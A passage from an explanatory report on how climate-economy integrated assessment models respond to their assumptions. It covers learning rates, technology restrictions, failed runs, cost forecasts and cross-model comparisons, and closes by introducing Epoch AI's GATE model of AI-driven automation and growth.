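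Modellers add growth limits and *floor costs*, levels below which a cost cannot fall, to stop a planner with perfect foresight from exploiting learning implausibly fast. If the floor in the ten-doublings example is 30% of the starting cost, the slow-learning technology still ends at 35%, but the fast-learning one stops at 30% instead of 11%. The learning rate then seems to make little difference, and modellers would see that the floor is the reason only by running the model with a lower one.

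Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for floor costs, and they found that actual solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors in IAMs. They also point out that floors and growth limits always push results towards more expensive and slower clean technology. Some growth limit is still reasonable, since building factories and training workers takes time, but its value deserves as much testing as the costs do.

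A single learning rate can also be too simple. In *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects*, Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025) separated savings due to larger units from savings due to experience. This explained the past costs of power technologies better, and they warn that modellers who rely on production alone may underestimate how far the costs of new technologies will fall.

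### Taking technologies away

The best-known tests of availability come from EMF27, a comparison organised by Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum. Kriegler, Weyant and colleagues (2014), in *The role of technology for achieving climate policy objectives*, describe how 18 models worked towards two targets for greenhouse gases in 2100, equivalent to 450 or 550 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. The lower target roughly corresponds to 2 °C of warming. The teams then repeated the runs with restrictions:

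- no *carbon capture and storage* (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and puts it underground
- at most 100 exajoules a year of modern bioenergy, compared with about 18 in 2008
- no new nuclear plants beyond those under construction
- at most 20% of electricity from wind and solar power.

The IPCC's 2014 assessment summarised the results as the rise in total cost over 2015–2100, discounted at 5% a year. The table gives the medians, with the range of the middle 68% of runs in brackets. The last column comes from Kriegler and colleagues and counts slightly more runs than the IPCC used.

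| Restriction | Cost rise, 550 ppm | Cost rise, 450 ppm | Models that reached 450 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CCS | 39% (18–78%) | 138% (29–297%) | 4 of 11 |
| Limited bioenergy | 18% (4–66%) | 64% (44–78%) | 9 of 11 |
| Nuclear phase-out | 13% (2–23%) | 7% (4–18%) | 9 of 10 |
| Limited wind and solar | 8% (5–15%) | 6% (2–29%) | 9 of 10 |

A rise of 138% would turn a 2% loss of consumption into a loss of nearly 5%. Kriegler and colleagues attribute the ranking to how easily each technology can be replaced. Nuclear, wind and solar power all make electricity, so the planner can use one in place of another. CCS and bioenergy also help with industry and transport, where the models have few cheap options. Together they can remove carbon dioxide from the air, because plants absorb it as they grow and CCS stores it when a power station burns them.

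The penalty for a nuclear phase-out looks smaller under the stricter target partly because it is a percentage of a larger cost. In most models, the 450 ppm target costs 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the 550 ppm target. If it costs twice as much, a 7% rise is about the same amount of money as a 14% rise under the weaker target. The medians also come from different sets of models.

The design of the tests favours CCS in several ways. The tests exclude CCS entirely, but let existing nuclear plants run to the end of their lives and allow wind and solar a fifth of the market. The 450 ppm target, unlike the 550 ppm target, permits overshoot before 2100, which makes late carbon removal valuable. Most of the models also used a discount rate of about 5%, which makes removal late in the century look cheap. CCS would probably be less valuable at a lower rate or with a limit on peak concentrations.

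When the teams limited all the supply technologies at once, none of ten models reached 450 ppm, and only six of nine reached 550 ppm. Faster gains in energy efficiency made the lower target easier to reach. With them, six of 11 models reached 450 ppm without CCS or a nuclear expansion, two more than when only CCS was excluded, without the faster efficiency gains. The IPCC's chapter on these scenarios reports that reducing energy demand by 20–30% by 2050 and 35–45% by 2100 roughly halved the cost of meeting a target. But the models did not count the cost of achieving those reductions, so this figure overstates the benefit.

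*Assessment of mitigation strategies as tools for risk management under future uncertainties* (Mori, Washida and colleagues, 2018) compared four IAMs and tested cases in which renewables cost half as much or had twice the potential. One of the models, GRAPE, had also taken part in EMF27. The study still found CCS, including its use with bioenergy, essential for strict targets. It also assumed a climate sensitivity of 3.6 °C, above the IPCC's best estimate of 3 °C, which shrinks the carbon budget and increases the need for carbon removal.

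### Runs that find no solution

A run has no solution if no mix of technologies satisfies all the constraints. For example, growth limits may keep emissions above the carbon budget however much the planner spends. Kriegler and colleagues took a failure to solve as a sign that the target was out of reach for that model under those assumptions, unless they could trace the failure to a numerical problem. The target might still be reachable in a different model or in the real world.

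These failures bias averages because a model without a solution has no cost to report. Consider four imaginary models, with costs in trillions of dollars:

| Model | All technologies | Without CCS |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | no solution |
| D | 4 | no solution |
| Average of reported costs | 2.5 | 3 |

Without CCS, costs doubled in models A and B, and models C and D could not meet the target at any price. The increase calculated from the averages is only 20%. Comparing each model with itself, as the EMF27 figures do, gives the correct increase of 100% for A and B but still omits C and D, where CCS matters most.

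The 138% figure for CCS therefore comes from only four of the 11 models that ran the scenario. If failures count as cost increases larger than any reported, the median of the 11 results is a failure and cannot be given as a percentage. Counting failures the same way for limited bioenergy, where nine of 11 models succeeded, would change the median only slightly. The table thus understates how much more these models depended on CCS than on any other technology.

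The opposite bias is also possible. The IPCC chapter notes that some models never included bioenergy with CCS. Restricting this technology adds no cost in those models, so it looks unimportant, even though its absence may already make strict targets hard to meet.

Analysts should at least report the number of failed runs alongside the average cost. They can also add an imaginary method of removing carbon dioxide at a prohibitive price, such as $5,000 a tonne, so that every run can meet its budget. The amount of imaginary removal then measures how far the model falls short. This distinguishes a model that needs it for 1% of emissions from one that needs it for 30%, when both would otherwise appear as "no solution".

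### Solar costs and the models' projections

In 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues varied costs instead of availability. They took future cost ranges for low-carbon technologies from expert surveys and used them in three models, GCAM, MARKAL_US and WITCH. Without a limit on emissions, the cost of nuclear energy affected future emissions more than any other cost. With a limit, the costs of biofuels and bioenergy mattered as well.

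Without climate policy, cheap nuclear power lowers emissions by replacing coal. This is consistent with the EMF27 finding that a nuclear phase-out made little difference, because that finding applies to scenarios with a fixed target. Emissions are then the same with or without nuclear power, and other clean sources of electricity can fill the gap at a moderate cost.

Bosetti's ranking also depends on the width of the experts' ranges. If the experts underestimated how far the cost of solar power could fall, that cost would seem unimportant in every model. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

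Way and colleagues measured how much the models had underestimated that fall. They examined 2,905 scenarios from nine IAM teams in AMPERE, a comparison project from the same period as EMF27. On average, the cost of installing solar systems fell by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020 in these scenarios, and no scenario had it falling by as much as 6% a year. The actual fall was 15% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by 23% in the average scenario but by 80% in reality, to about a quarter of the average projection.

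Way and colleagues found the same kind of error for wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The models did better on fossil fuels. The modellers call the results projections rather than forecasts, but the cost assumptions still determined which technologies the planner chose.

These errors change how to read the EMF27 table. The 20% cap on wind and solar could not raise costs much in a model where they were too expensive to use far beyond 20% anyway. With today's costs, the model would use much more of both without the cap, so the cap would probably raise costs more. Cheap batteries should also make CCS and bioenergy less important, since the IPCC chapter reports that models rely on them less when transport can run on electricity. Measuring these effects would require new runs with revised growth limits and floor costs as well as revised starting prices.

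Cost assumptions may not be the main reason scenarios disagree about solar power. *Sources of uncertainty in long-term global scenarios of solar photovoltaic technology* (Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2021) covers 1,550 scenarios, in which solar capacity in 2050 differed by a factor of about 100. A statistical model accounted for much of this spread without any cost data, using general features such as the type of organisation behind a scenario, the type of energy model and the assumed policies. Scenarios in the IPCC's collection consistently had less solar power and higher capital costs than the others.

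Eker (2021), in *Drivers of photovoltaic uncertainty*, stressed how much this finding differs from the usual view that technical and economic assumptions cause the spread. But the statistics don't rule that view out. An organisation that is optimistic about solar power may also enter low costs in its model, so its type can predict the result partly because it predicts the costs. Running one organisation's model with another's costs would separate the effect of costs from that of organisation type. In pv magazine's *Guessing game with 1550 PV outcome scenarios* (2021), Jaxa-Rozen said the IPCC's figures were low because its scenarios were mainly designed to explore climate policies and detailed modelling of solar power came late.

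### Forecasting costs from past data

Way and colleagues proposed replacing the modeller's assumed cost range with one from historical data. They added a random error to Wright's law, which in simplified form gives

log c(t+1) − log c(t) = −b · [log x(t+1) − log x(t)] + ε

The analyst estimates b and the typical size of the error ε from past data, so a technology with a short or erratic record gets a wider forecast range. To test the method, researchers chose various past dates and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the data available at each date. Across about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors were about as large as the method predicted.

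These tests used the production that actually followed each forecast date, and therefore show that the method can predict costs when given the correct production figures. Those figures do not exist yet for 2050, so Way and colleagues specified three scenarios by hand. Fossil fuels largely disappear by about 2050 in the fast transition and by about 2070 in the slow one, and they continue to dominate if there is no transition. All three scenarios provide the same energy services.

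| | Fast transition compared with no transition |
|---|---|
| Expected saving to 2070, discounted at 1.4% | about $12 trillion |
| Expected saving to 2070, discounted at 5% | about $5 trillion |
| Expected saving in the year 2050 | $514 billion |
| Chance that the fast transition is cheaper | about 80% at any of the discount rates |

These savings exclude avoided climate damage. The discount rate changes only their size, whereas in DICE it can determine whether the benefits of strict climate policy exceed its costs. Using Moore's law instead of the original equation gave similar results. At a discount rate of 1.4%, a scenario that relied mainly on nuclear power cost about $25 trillion more than no transition.

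The fast transition reaches nearly zero energy emissions without CCS, whereas most of the EMF27 models could not meet the 450 ppm target without it. Lower solar and battery costs are one reason. Another is that Way and colleagues set the growth of each technology themselves, so no growth limit could make the scenario fail. They had solar, wind and batteries grow somewhat more slowly than in the past for about a decade before growth levelled off. Running the EMF27 models with Way and colleagues' costs, first with the original growth limits and then with looser ones, would show how much each reason contributes.

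The same choice limits what the study can predict. It estimates what a fast transition would cost, but low costs may not be enough to make one happen. Quartz reported that adoption had lagged behind falling costs because of politics and resistance from established energy companies. In the same article, Gambhir raised the possibility of a price floor, after a jump in polysilicon costs pushed solar prices up in early 2021. One rise is weak evidence for a permanent floor, but the tests of the method covered only 20 years and the scenarios run for 50.

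Fixed scenarios are also biased against clean energy. If solar power or electrolysers turned out to be expensive, people would switch to something else, but a fixed scenario assumes they keep buying them. Way and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the cost of a fast transition in the worst cases. Because they lacked detailed historical data, they also pessimistically assumed that the unit costs of electricity grids will stay at today's level.

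Trutnevyte, Zielonka and Wen (2022) welcomed the result as good news for climate policy in *Crystal ball to foresee energy technology progress?*, a commentary in the same issue of *Joule*. They thought the result reopened the debate about probabilistic methods in IAMs. Adopting such methods would be a substantial change for large models, which usually explore a few cost paths without assigning them probabilities.

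### Technology diffusion without optimisation

Another way to avoid sudden swings is to drop the assumption of a cost-minimising planner. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2017) describes FTT (Future Technology Transformations), a group of models that simulate how technologies spread through electricity generation, transport and household heating. A macroeconomic model, E3ME, supplies FTT with energy demand, and FTT supplies E3ME with prices and investment.

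Investors in FTT differ from one another, so a small price change alters only some of their decisions. A common formula for such choices gives the share of investors who prefer solar to wind as

F = 1 / (1 + e^((p_solar − p_wind)/v))

where v measures how much investors differ. If v is $10, a fall in the price of solar from $51 to $49, with wind at $50, raises the share from 47.5% to 52.5%. In the cost-minimising model, the same fall moved it from nothing to everything.

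New technologies also need time to spread, because few people know them and few firms can build them. In the simplest models of this kind, a technology's market share S changes at the rate

dS/dt = a · S · (1 − S)

Growth is slow when S is small, fastest when S is one half, and slow again near saturation. The equation itself therefore limits growth, and a subsidy that raises S early can have lasting effects. FTT still includes limits on natural resources, such as good sites for wind power. The model always finds a solution because the user checks the climate target only at the end. If the chosen policies are too weak, the run misses the target.

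But the speed a has to be estimated or assumed. In the simple equation, a technology that starts with 2% of the market reaches half of it after 19 years if a is 0.2 a year. It takes 13 years if a is 50% higher and 39 years if a is 50% lower.

In *Using Integrated Assessment Models to Achieve the Paris Climate Target*, Sognnæs (2019) found a similar weakness in the version of FTT for electricity. Sognnæs varied learning rates, investors' discount rates, the time it takes to build plants, plant lifetimes and a scaling parameter, each uniformly within 50% of its standard value. The predictions were highly sensitive to the scaling parameter, whose correct value is very uncertain.

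Varying every parameter by the same percentage is as crude here as it was for DICE. Build times are much better known than the scaling parameter, so realistic ranges might make the scaling parameter look even more important. Sognnæs concludes that FTT and cost-minimising models depend on similar unknowns about the pace of technological change. Optimising models include that pace as a growth limit and FTT includes it in the diffusion equation, but in both cases its value has to come from outside the model.

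## Comparing whole models with one another

Modelling teams often run several complete models on the same question and compare the results. This covers many more structural differences than switching equations inside one model. But whole models usually differ in their inputs too, so the gap between two results reflects both structure and inputs.

Suppose two models calculate emissions in 2100, in billions of tonnes, from the economy's yearly growth rate g, in per cent:

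Model A: 20 + 10g

Model B: 10 + 20g

Team A assumes growth of 3% and team B assumes 2%. Both report 50, so their models appear to agree. If both use 2%, A reports 40 and B reports 50. If both use 3%, A reports 50 and B reports 70. Giving the models the same inputs, which modellers call *harmonisation*, exposes the structural difference between them. A single harmonised run measures that difference at only one growth rate, though, and here the gap is 10 at 2% and 20 at 3%.

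### What teams can harmonise

Henke and colleagues compared 11 models of Europe's energy system, six of them IAMs. They matched population and economic output in the global models to the middle Shared Socioeconomic Pathway, SSP2, and aligned the models with historical data as far as possible. The models' regions also needed reconciling. For example, four of the IAMs divide Europe into west and east, but one of those four counts Turkey as part of the west. Other inputs, such as technology costs, could still differ, so the remaining spread in results is not purely structural.

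Some quantities are inputs to one model and results of another. Tang and Pianosi, in *An input–output sensitivity analysis of climate–economy integrated assessment models*, note that GCAM takes economic output as an input, while in MESSAGEix and REMIND it can respond to climate policy. Teams can set economic output to the same values in all three models for a reference run without new policies. But keeping it the same under a carbon tax would remove one of the structural differences they want to measure.

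### The spread in the IPCC's scenarios

Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2023), in *Spread in climate policy scenarios unravelled*, studied the scenario database behind the IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation. They started with 1,202 scenarios that had passed a check against historical data and included an estimate of the resulting warming. The scenarios came from 44 versions of 13 model frameworks, and two models supplied 49% of the entries in the database.

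Such an imbalance distorts simple averages. The table shows solar power in 2050 in two imaginary models, in arbitrary units.

| | Weak climate target | Strict climate target |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 120 |

If the database has nine strict-target runs from A and one from B, average solar power under that target is 48, compared with 80 if the two models are weighted equally. An imbalance also makes it hard to separate the effects of model and target, because a model that mostly ran strict targets will look different from the others for that reason alone.

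Dekker and colleagues therefore balanced the data. They merged versions of the same model and sorted the scenarios into the IPCC's climate categories, which range from C1 (1.5 °C in 2100 with little or no overshoot) to C8 (above 4 °C). After they dropped C8 and the models with fewer than ten entries, nine models and seven categories remained. The procedure then has four steps:

1. For each pair of model and category, draw 3,000 scenarios at random, with replacement.
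2. Combine the draws, so that every pair has the same weight.
3. Use Sobol's method to divide the variance of each result between model, category, their interaction and a remainder.
4. Repeat the procedure 100 times and average the shares.

If S_c, S_m and S_cm are the shares for category, model and interaction, the three final indices are

F_c = S_c + ½S_cm

F_m = S_m + ½S_cm

F_o = 1 − F_c − F_m

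F_o covers all other scenario assumptions. In the solar example, the model alone accounts for 64% of the variance, the target for 29% and the interaction for 7%, so F_m is 68% and F_c is 32%. Yet solar power doubles in both models when the target becomes strict, so the model share can be high even when models agree completely on the direction of change. Nitrous oxide is a real example. Its emissions fall in every model in ambitious scenarios, but the differences in level between models are larger than the cuts.

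| Result | Main source of spread |
|---|---|
| Total greenhouse gases, carbon dioxide, methane | Climate outcome |
| Coal power without carbon capture | Climate outcome |
| Total renewable electricity | Climate outcome until 2050, then model |
| Wind power | Climate outcome in 2030, then model |
| Solar power after 2030 | Model |
| Nuclear power, hydropower, biomass without carbon capture | Model, already in 2030 |
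| Oil in transport | Model at first, climate outcome after 2050 |
| Electricity and biofuels in transport | Model |
| Hydrogen in transport | Model, with a notable part from other assumptions |

The result for emissions is close to circular, because analysts assign each scenario to a category according to the warming its emissions cause. The contrast between totals and individual technologies is more informative. All the models have to replace coal to reach a low category, but they replace it with different mixes of technologies. Small differences in assumed costs can cause this, as in the earlier wind and solar example. Dekker and colleagues also warn that some model differences reflect equally plausible futures rather than a lack of knowledge.

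The choice of model explains about 60% of the spread in electricity use in transport, industry and buildings, but only about 40% of the spread in electricity's share of each sector's energy use. Part of the difference between models therefore comes from total energy demand.

A single unusual model can also produce a high F_m. In 2050, one model's median for bioenergy in transport is 4 to 40 times those of the others. Recalculating the indices with each model left out in turn would show whether the disagreement is general. Splitting the interaction equally is also arbitrary, though it usually has little effect. The interaction averages 16% of the variance in 2050, but it reaches 25–35% for fossil fuels in electricity late in the century.

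### Why other assumptions seem to matter so little

F_o rarely dominates. For sources of electricity, it ranges from 6% to 41% and is highest for total power generation with carbon capture in 2050. A reader might conclude that economic growth, lifestyles and technology preferences hardly affect the results.

But the database contains little variety in these assumptions. Most of its scenarios use SSP2 and minimise cost, and the resampling does not correct this. If every team assumed the same population path, population would explain none of the spread, however strongly it affected the results. F_o also includes differences between versions of the same model, so the part due to deliberate changes in assumptions is even smaller.

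Small groups of scenarios reduce F_o further. The model COFFEE has only one scenario in C1, and drawing it 3,000 times adds no variety, so that pair of model and category contributes nothing to F_o. That one scenario also has as much weight in the analysis as all 84 of REMIND's scenarios in C3 together.

### Changing the storyline in six models

A designed experiment can supply the missing variety. In *Sensitivity of projected long-term CO2 emissions across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2017), Marangoni, Tavoni and colleagues had six IAM teams run the same grid of scenarios. They divided the pathways' assumptions into five groups and changed each group from its SSP2 values to those of SSP1, a more sustainable world, or SSP3, a fragmented world with slow growth.

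For each group, the teams ran each model once with only that group changed and once with every other group changed and that one left at SSP2. The difference between the second run and a run with all groups changed is the group's total effect, including its interactions. In the earlier two-switch example, A alone adds 10, but its total effect is 30. This design needs 23 runs per model to cover both pathways, and it does not show which groups interact with each other.

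The table gives the total effects on cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, without climate policy. Each cell shows the median and full range across the models.

| Assumptions changed | To SSP1, 2010–2050 | To SSP1, 2050–2090 | To SSP3, 2010–2050 | To SSP3, 2050–2090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups | −12% (−20 to −5) | −27% (−38 to −21) | 13% (−3 to 31) | 10% (8 to 35) |
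| Energy intensity | −10% (−18 to −6) | −21% (−40 to −8) | 9% (2 to 29) | 24% (4 to 44) |
| Income per person | 5% (3 to 8) | 12% (7 to 16) | −9% (−21 to −3) | −44% (−86 to −35) |
| Fossil fuel availability | −2% (−8 to 0) | −5% (−23 to 0) | 4% (0 to 8) | 17% (0 to 21) |
| Low-carbon technology | −2% (−6 to 2) | −4% (−16 to 3) | 2% (0 to 6) | 4% (2 to 11) |
| Population | −1% (−2 to 0) | −5% (−12 to −2) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 1% (−5 to 8) |

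Energy intensity (energy use per unit of output) and income affect emissions most. The direction of each effect is the same in all the models, but the size varies. SSP3's less efficient energy use raises emissions up to 2050 by 2% in one model and by 29% in another. The two effects partly cancel in both pathways, so the total change under SSP3 after 2050 is small even though each effect is large.

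Interactions are also substantial. Raising incomes alone to their SSP1 level increases emissions up to 2050 by a median of 8%, but the total effect, which includes interactions, is only 5%, because extra income causes fewer emissions in an efficient economy.

The ranking depends on how much each factor differs between the pathways. Population barely differs before 2050, so it can have little effect. When Marangoni and colleagues adjusted for the size of each change, fossil fuel resources and technology gained importance. The ranges across models partly reflect how each team translated the storylines into its own parameters, as well as differences in model structure. The teams also aligned quantities such as energy use per unit of output, which may have hidden some real differences in how the models determine energy demand.

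These results do not contradict the low F_o in the IPCC database. Marangoni and colleagues let emissions change, either without climate policy or with a fixed carbon price path, whereas Dekker and colleagues compared scenarios within climate categories. If faster growth raises emissions, the planner must cut emissions further to stay in the same category, or the scenario moves to a warmer category and the change counts as an effect of climate outcome.

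### Which effects stand out from model differences

*Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* used runs from five of these six models to track the effects from 2020 to 2090. It treats the models as repeated measurements of the same process. An effect is statistically significant in a given period if its average across the models is large compared with the differences between them.

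Energy intensity and income were significant in both comparisons. The direct effect of SSP1's better energy efficiency grew steadily, while that of its higher income weakened after 2070. Fossil fuel availability was significant only in the move to SSP3. Interactions were significant only for income in the move to SSP1, and only in 2059.

These tests need care because an effect can fail them either by being small in every model or by being large in some and absent in others. The second case is important structural uncertainty, but a table of significance levels does not distinguish it from the first. Five models that borrow data and methods from one another are also not independent measurements.

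The paper concludes that either the pathways are too finely divided for these models or the models need to converge. Convergence would make more effects significant, but if teams achieved it by copying one another's equations, the projections would be no more accurate.

### Six models with the same uncertainty

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) directly compares differences between models with uncertainty about their inputs. The researchers used six models (DICE, FUND, GCAM, IGSM, MERGE and WITCH) and varied population growth, growth in output per person, and climate sensitivity. Each modeling team ran a grid of up to 125 combinations of these inputs around its own baseline. The researchers then fitted a quadratic approximation to each model's results and ran it with a million random draws, using the same probability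 distributions for every model.

Even these three inputs were hard to harmonise. The models represent technological progress so differently that the teams had to match the growth of output per person instead, with each team adjusting its own model's technology parameters. The teams had to leave out uncertainty about technology costs because no single measure worked in every model.

With each team's baseline inputs, projected warming in 2100 was between 3.75 and 4.25 °C. Gillingham and colleagues suspect that the results are so close partly because teams had revised their models after earlier comparisons. The models diverged when inputs moved away from the baselines. One extra degree of climate sensitivity raised warming in 2100 two and a half times as much in some models as in others.

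They report the standard deviation of the model averages as a fraction of the total standard deviation. Squaring this ratio gives the share of variance, which is easier to compare with a Sobol index.

| Result | Ratio of standard deviations | Share of variance between models |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output, 2100 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Warming, 2100 | 0.26 | 7% |
| Population, 2100 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 0.38 | 14% |
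| Climate damage, 2100 | 0.45 | 20% |
| Social cost of carbon, 2020 | 0.80 | 64% |

Uncertainty about the three inputs is much larger than the differences between models for everything except the SCC. The SCC is an exception mainly because of FUND's damage function. The median SCC is $2 in FUND, compared with $18 in DICE and $15 in WITCH, which use similar quadratic damage functions. The other three models do not calculate damage, so the last two rows compare only DICE, WITCH and FUND.

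The shares are an imperfect measure of structure. The 8% for population must largely reflect different baselines, since most of these models take population as an input. The calculation also misses some structural differences, because it compares only model averages. If growth in the example at the start of this section is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, model A gives emissions of 20 or 40, and model B gives 10 or 50. Both average 30, so the share between models is zero, although B responds twice as strongly to growth. In the study, such differences in response also count as uncertainty about inputs.

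### Three models used by banks

The NGFS climate scenarios for banks come from GCAM, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and REMIND-MAgPIE. All three use SSP2, but their results differ even for the same target. In the scenario that reaches net zero in 2050, carbon storage in China is highest in GCAM, while storage in Europe is highest in MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM. The choice of model can therefore change how risky a company looks.

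Tang and Pianosi looked for the cause with a method called PAWN, which measures how much the distribution of a result changes once an input is known:

S = max |F(y) − F(y | x)|

F(y) is the share of all results at or below y, and F(y | x) is the same share when the input has the value x. The maximum is over y, and the analyst summarises S over the values of x. The method was applied to 13 social and economic variables. For carbon storage, total emissions, economic output and population stood out in GCAM, but no variable stood out in the other two models. For the cost of renewable power, land-use change ranked first in all three models.

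But nobody reran the models with different inputs. All the variation comes from differences between regions and years within finished scenarios, where many variables change together. If a modeller enters a wind cost that falls by 2% every year, and output rises every year, output will predict the cost almost perfectly even if the model contains no link between them. The high rank of land-use change for renewable costs may be a coincidence of this kind.

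Tang and Pianosi acknowledge that their analysis does not fully explain how inputs affect the results, but they suggest that financial institutions should choose the model whose drivers match their own beliefs. Because the evidence about drivers is weak, testing a portfolio against all three models is safer.

### Why the rankings differ

| Study | What varies | Where model differences appear |
|---|---|---|
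| Dekker and colleagues | Whatever teams submitted | The index F_m, with half the interaction |
| Marangoni and colleagues | Five groups of assumptions | The range of effects across models |
| *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing* | The same five groups, year by year | The error term in the significance tests |
| Gillingham and colleagues | Three inputs with probability distributions | The spread of model averages |
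| Tang and Pianosi | Regions and years | Three separate rankings, with no overall share |

Model differences seem large in one study and small in another partly because the studies vary their inputs over different ranges. Gillingham and colleagues gave growth in output per person a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points a year, based on a survey of economists. Growth that is one standard deviation higher makes people 2.7 times as rich after 90 years as they would otherwise be. Growth varies much less in a database built mostly around SSP2.

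Model differences explain 7% of the variance in warming, so the rest is about 13 times as large. If the analyst cut the standard deviations of all three inputs to a quarter of their original values, and the models responded in proportion, the rest would shrink by a factor of 16. By a rough calculation, model differences would then explain about 55% of the variance, although no model had changed.

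The studies also examine different results. Gillingham and colleagues compared totals such as emissions and warming, but not individual technologies, for which the choice of model matters most in the IPCC database. Uncertainty about growth may dominate projections of warming while the choice of model dominates projections of solar power. Recording each model's technology mix in Gillingham's design would test this.

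### What a collection of submitted runs represents

A scenario database records what modelling teams chose to run and submit. If 70% of its scenarios use a technology, this does not mean the technology has a 70% chance of success. A team could shift the median result by adding 100 runs of one model, without any new evidence about the world.

Balancing the models solves that problem, but equal weights are also a judgement, since nothing shows that the nine models are equally good. Resampling cannot add missing scenarios either. Dekker and colleagues point out that biases common to the whole modelling community remain, and they call for more scenarios with low or no economic growth, different lifestyles, and technology choices that depend on more than cost. Runs that produced no solution are usually missing too.

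The range of model results in a database can greatly understate the uncertainty. Many models take population from the same projections, so their population figures differ far less than demographers' uncertainty warrants. In Gillingham's comparison, the standard deviation of warming in 2100 was 0.26 °C across the model averages, but the total standard deviation was 0.95 °C. The spread of the averages therefore understated the full uncertainty by a factor of almost four.

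Such a collection is better suited to showing what is possible within the models, because one run is enough to show it. Several models use no hydrogen in transport in 2100 even in some of the most ambitious scenarios, so those models can meet strict targets without it. The absence of a scenario is weaker evidence that the models can't produce it, since perhaps nobody tried.

Dekker and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis on a database that represents the socioeconomic pathways well for every combination of model and climate category. With nine models, seven categories and five pathways, running each combination once would take 315 runs, about a quarter of the number they started with. Some combinations might have no solution.

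## How the GATE model of AI automation responds to its assumptions

In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), an integrated assessment model of automation. As in DICE, a social planner with perfect foresight divides output between consumption and investment. Growth in GATE pays for AI, which speeds up further growth, whereas growth in DICE causes warming, which slows it.

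### From investment to automated tasks

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), starts from *effective compute*, the number of calculations available each year, adjusted for the quality of the software:

C = Q · S

Q is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1. The planner can buy chips or pay for research into better chips and software. Better software improves every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new purchases. Software efficiency grows at the yearly rate

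θ · S^(−φ) · R^λ

where R is research spending, φ sets how much harder each further improvement becomes, and θ fits the formula to recent progress. The paper estimates λ at 0.14, so doubling the rate of progress takes about 140 times as much money. Hardware follows the same formula, and both slow down as they approach assumed limits.

Buying many chips at once is also expensive. If x is the number of chips bought in a year as a share of the existing stock, the *adjustment cost* multiplies their price by

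[(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] / 8x

In GATE, increasing the stock of chips by a quarter costs twice the normal price per chip, and doubling it in a year costs ten times the normal price. Doubling the stock of ordinary buildings and machines costs only 1.5 times the normal price.

The planner uses some of the compute to train AI systems, and the amount determines which tasks they can do. GATE ranks all tasks in the economy by difficulty and assumes that machines already do 10% of them. Automation stays at 10% until training compute passes a threshold, about 10^30.6 operations with the default settings. Beyond that, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of all tasks, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 operations. The largest training run at the start used about 5 × 10^25 operations, but letting a system compute for longer while it does a task can have the same effect as up to 300 times more training.

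The remaining compute runs *digital workers*. A digital worker on the hardest task needs a billion times as much compute as one on the easiest. At the initial price of chips, the hardware for one worker costs $1 million on the hardest task and a tenth of a cent on the easiest.

There is little evidence for these numbers. The requirement for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and the paper allows values from 10^33 to 10^41.

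### From automated tasks to output

GATE combines the work on all tasks into one quantity, L, and then adds capital, K:

L = (∫ Lᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A · L^0.65 · K^0.35

Lᵢ is the work that people and AI do on task i, and A is a constant. The *substitution parameter* ρ (unrelated to the ρ in the Ramsey formula) is always negative, which makes tasks complements, so extra work on one task adds little if the others get much less. The default is −0.65, and users can choose values from −5 to −0.2.

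The formulas imply a limit on output at each stage of automation. The table gives that limit as a multiple of output with no automation, assuming unlimited digital workers on the automated tasks and a fixed amount of capital. It covers two cases, one in which displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and one in which they cannot change tasks.

| Tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, no moves | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, no moves |
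|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

The assumptions about ρ and worker mobility reinforce each other. With the default ρ and mobile workers, automating 70% of tasks can raise output sevenfold. With the strictest ρ and workers who cannot move, the same automation raises output by at most 17%, or 27% once capital has caught up.

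### The planner's choice

The planner chooses all investment, and the split between training and running AI, to maximise

W = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) · [c^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth of 0.25% a year, β is a discount rate of 5%, and η is 1.45. This is almost the same objective as in DICE. The solver can stop at a local optimum, so Epoch AI advises users to change the settings slightly and see whether a surprising result persists.

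Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reported that the planner immediately devoted 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) gave fuller results, with AI investment of $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output, and economic growth of 23% in 2027. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%.

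The planner invests heavily because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that. Getting such AI six months sooner could therefore justify spending up to about $25 trillion.

Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call the 23% figure "far too aggressive to be plausible". They present the model as a source of qualitative insights, and Epoch's documentation describes the model's results as conditional forecasts.

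### Three add-ons

Epoch built three optional changes to make the results less extreme.

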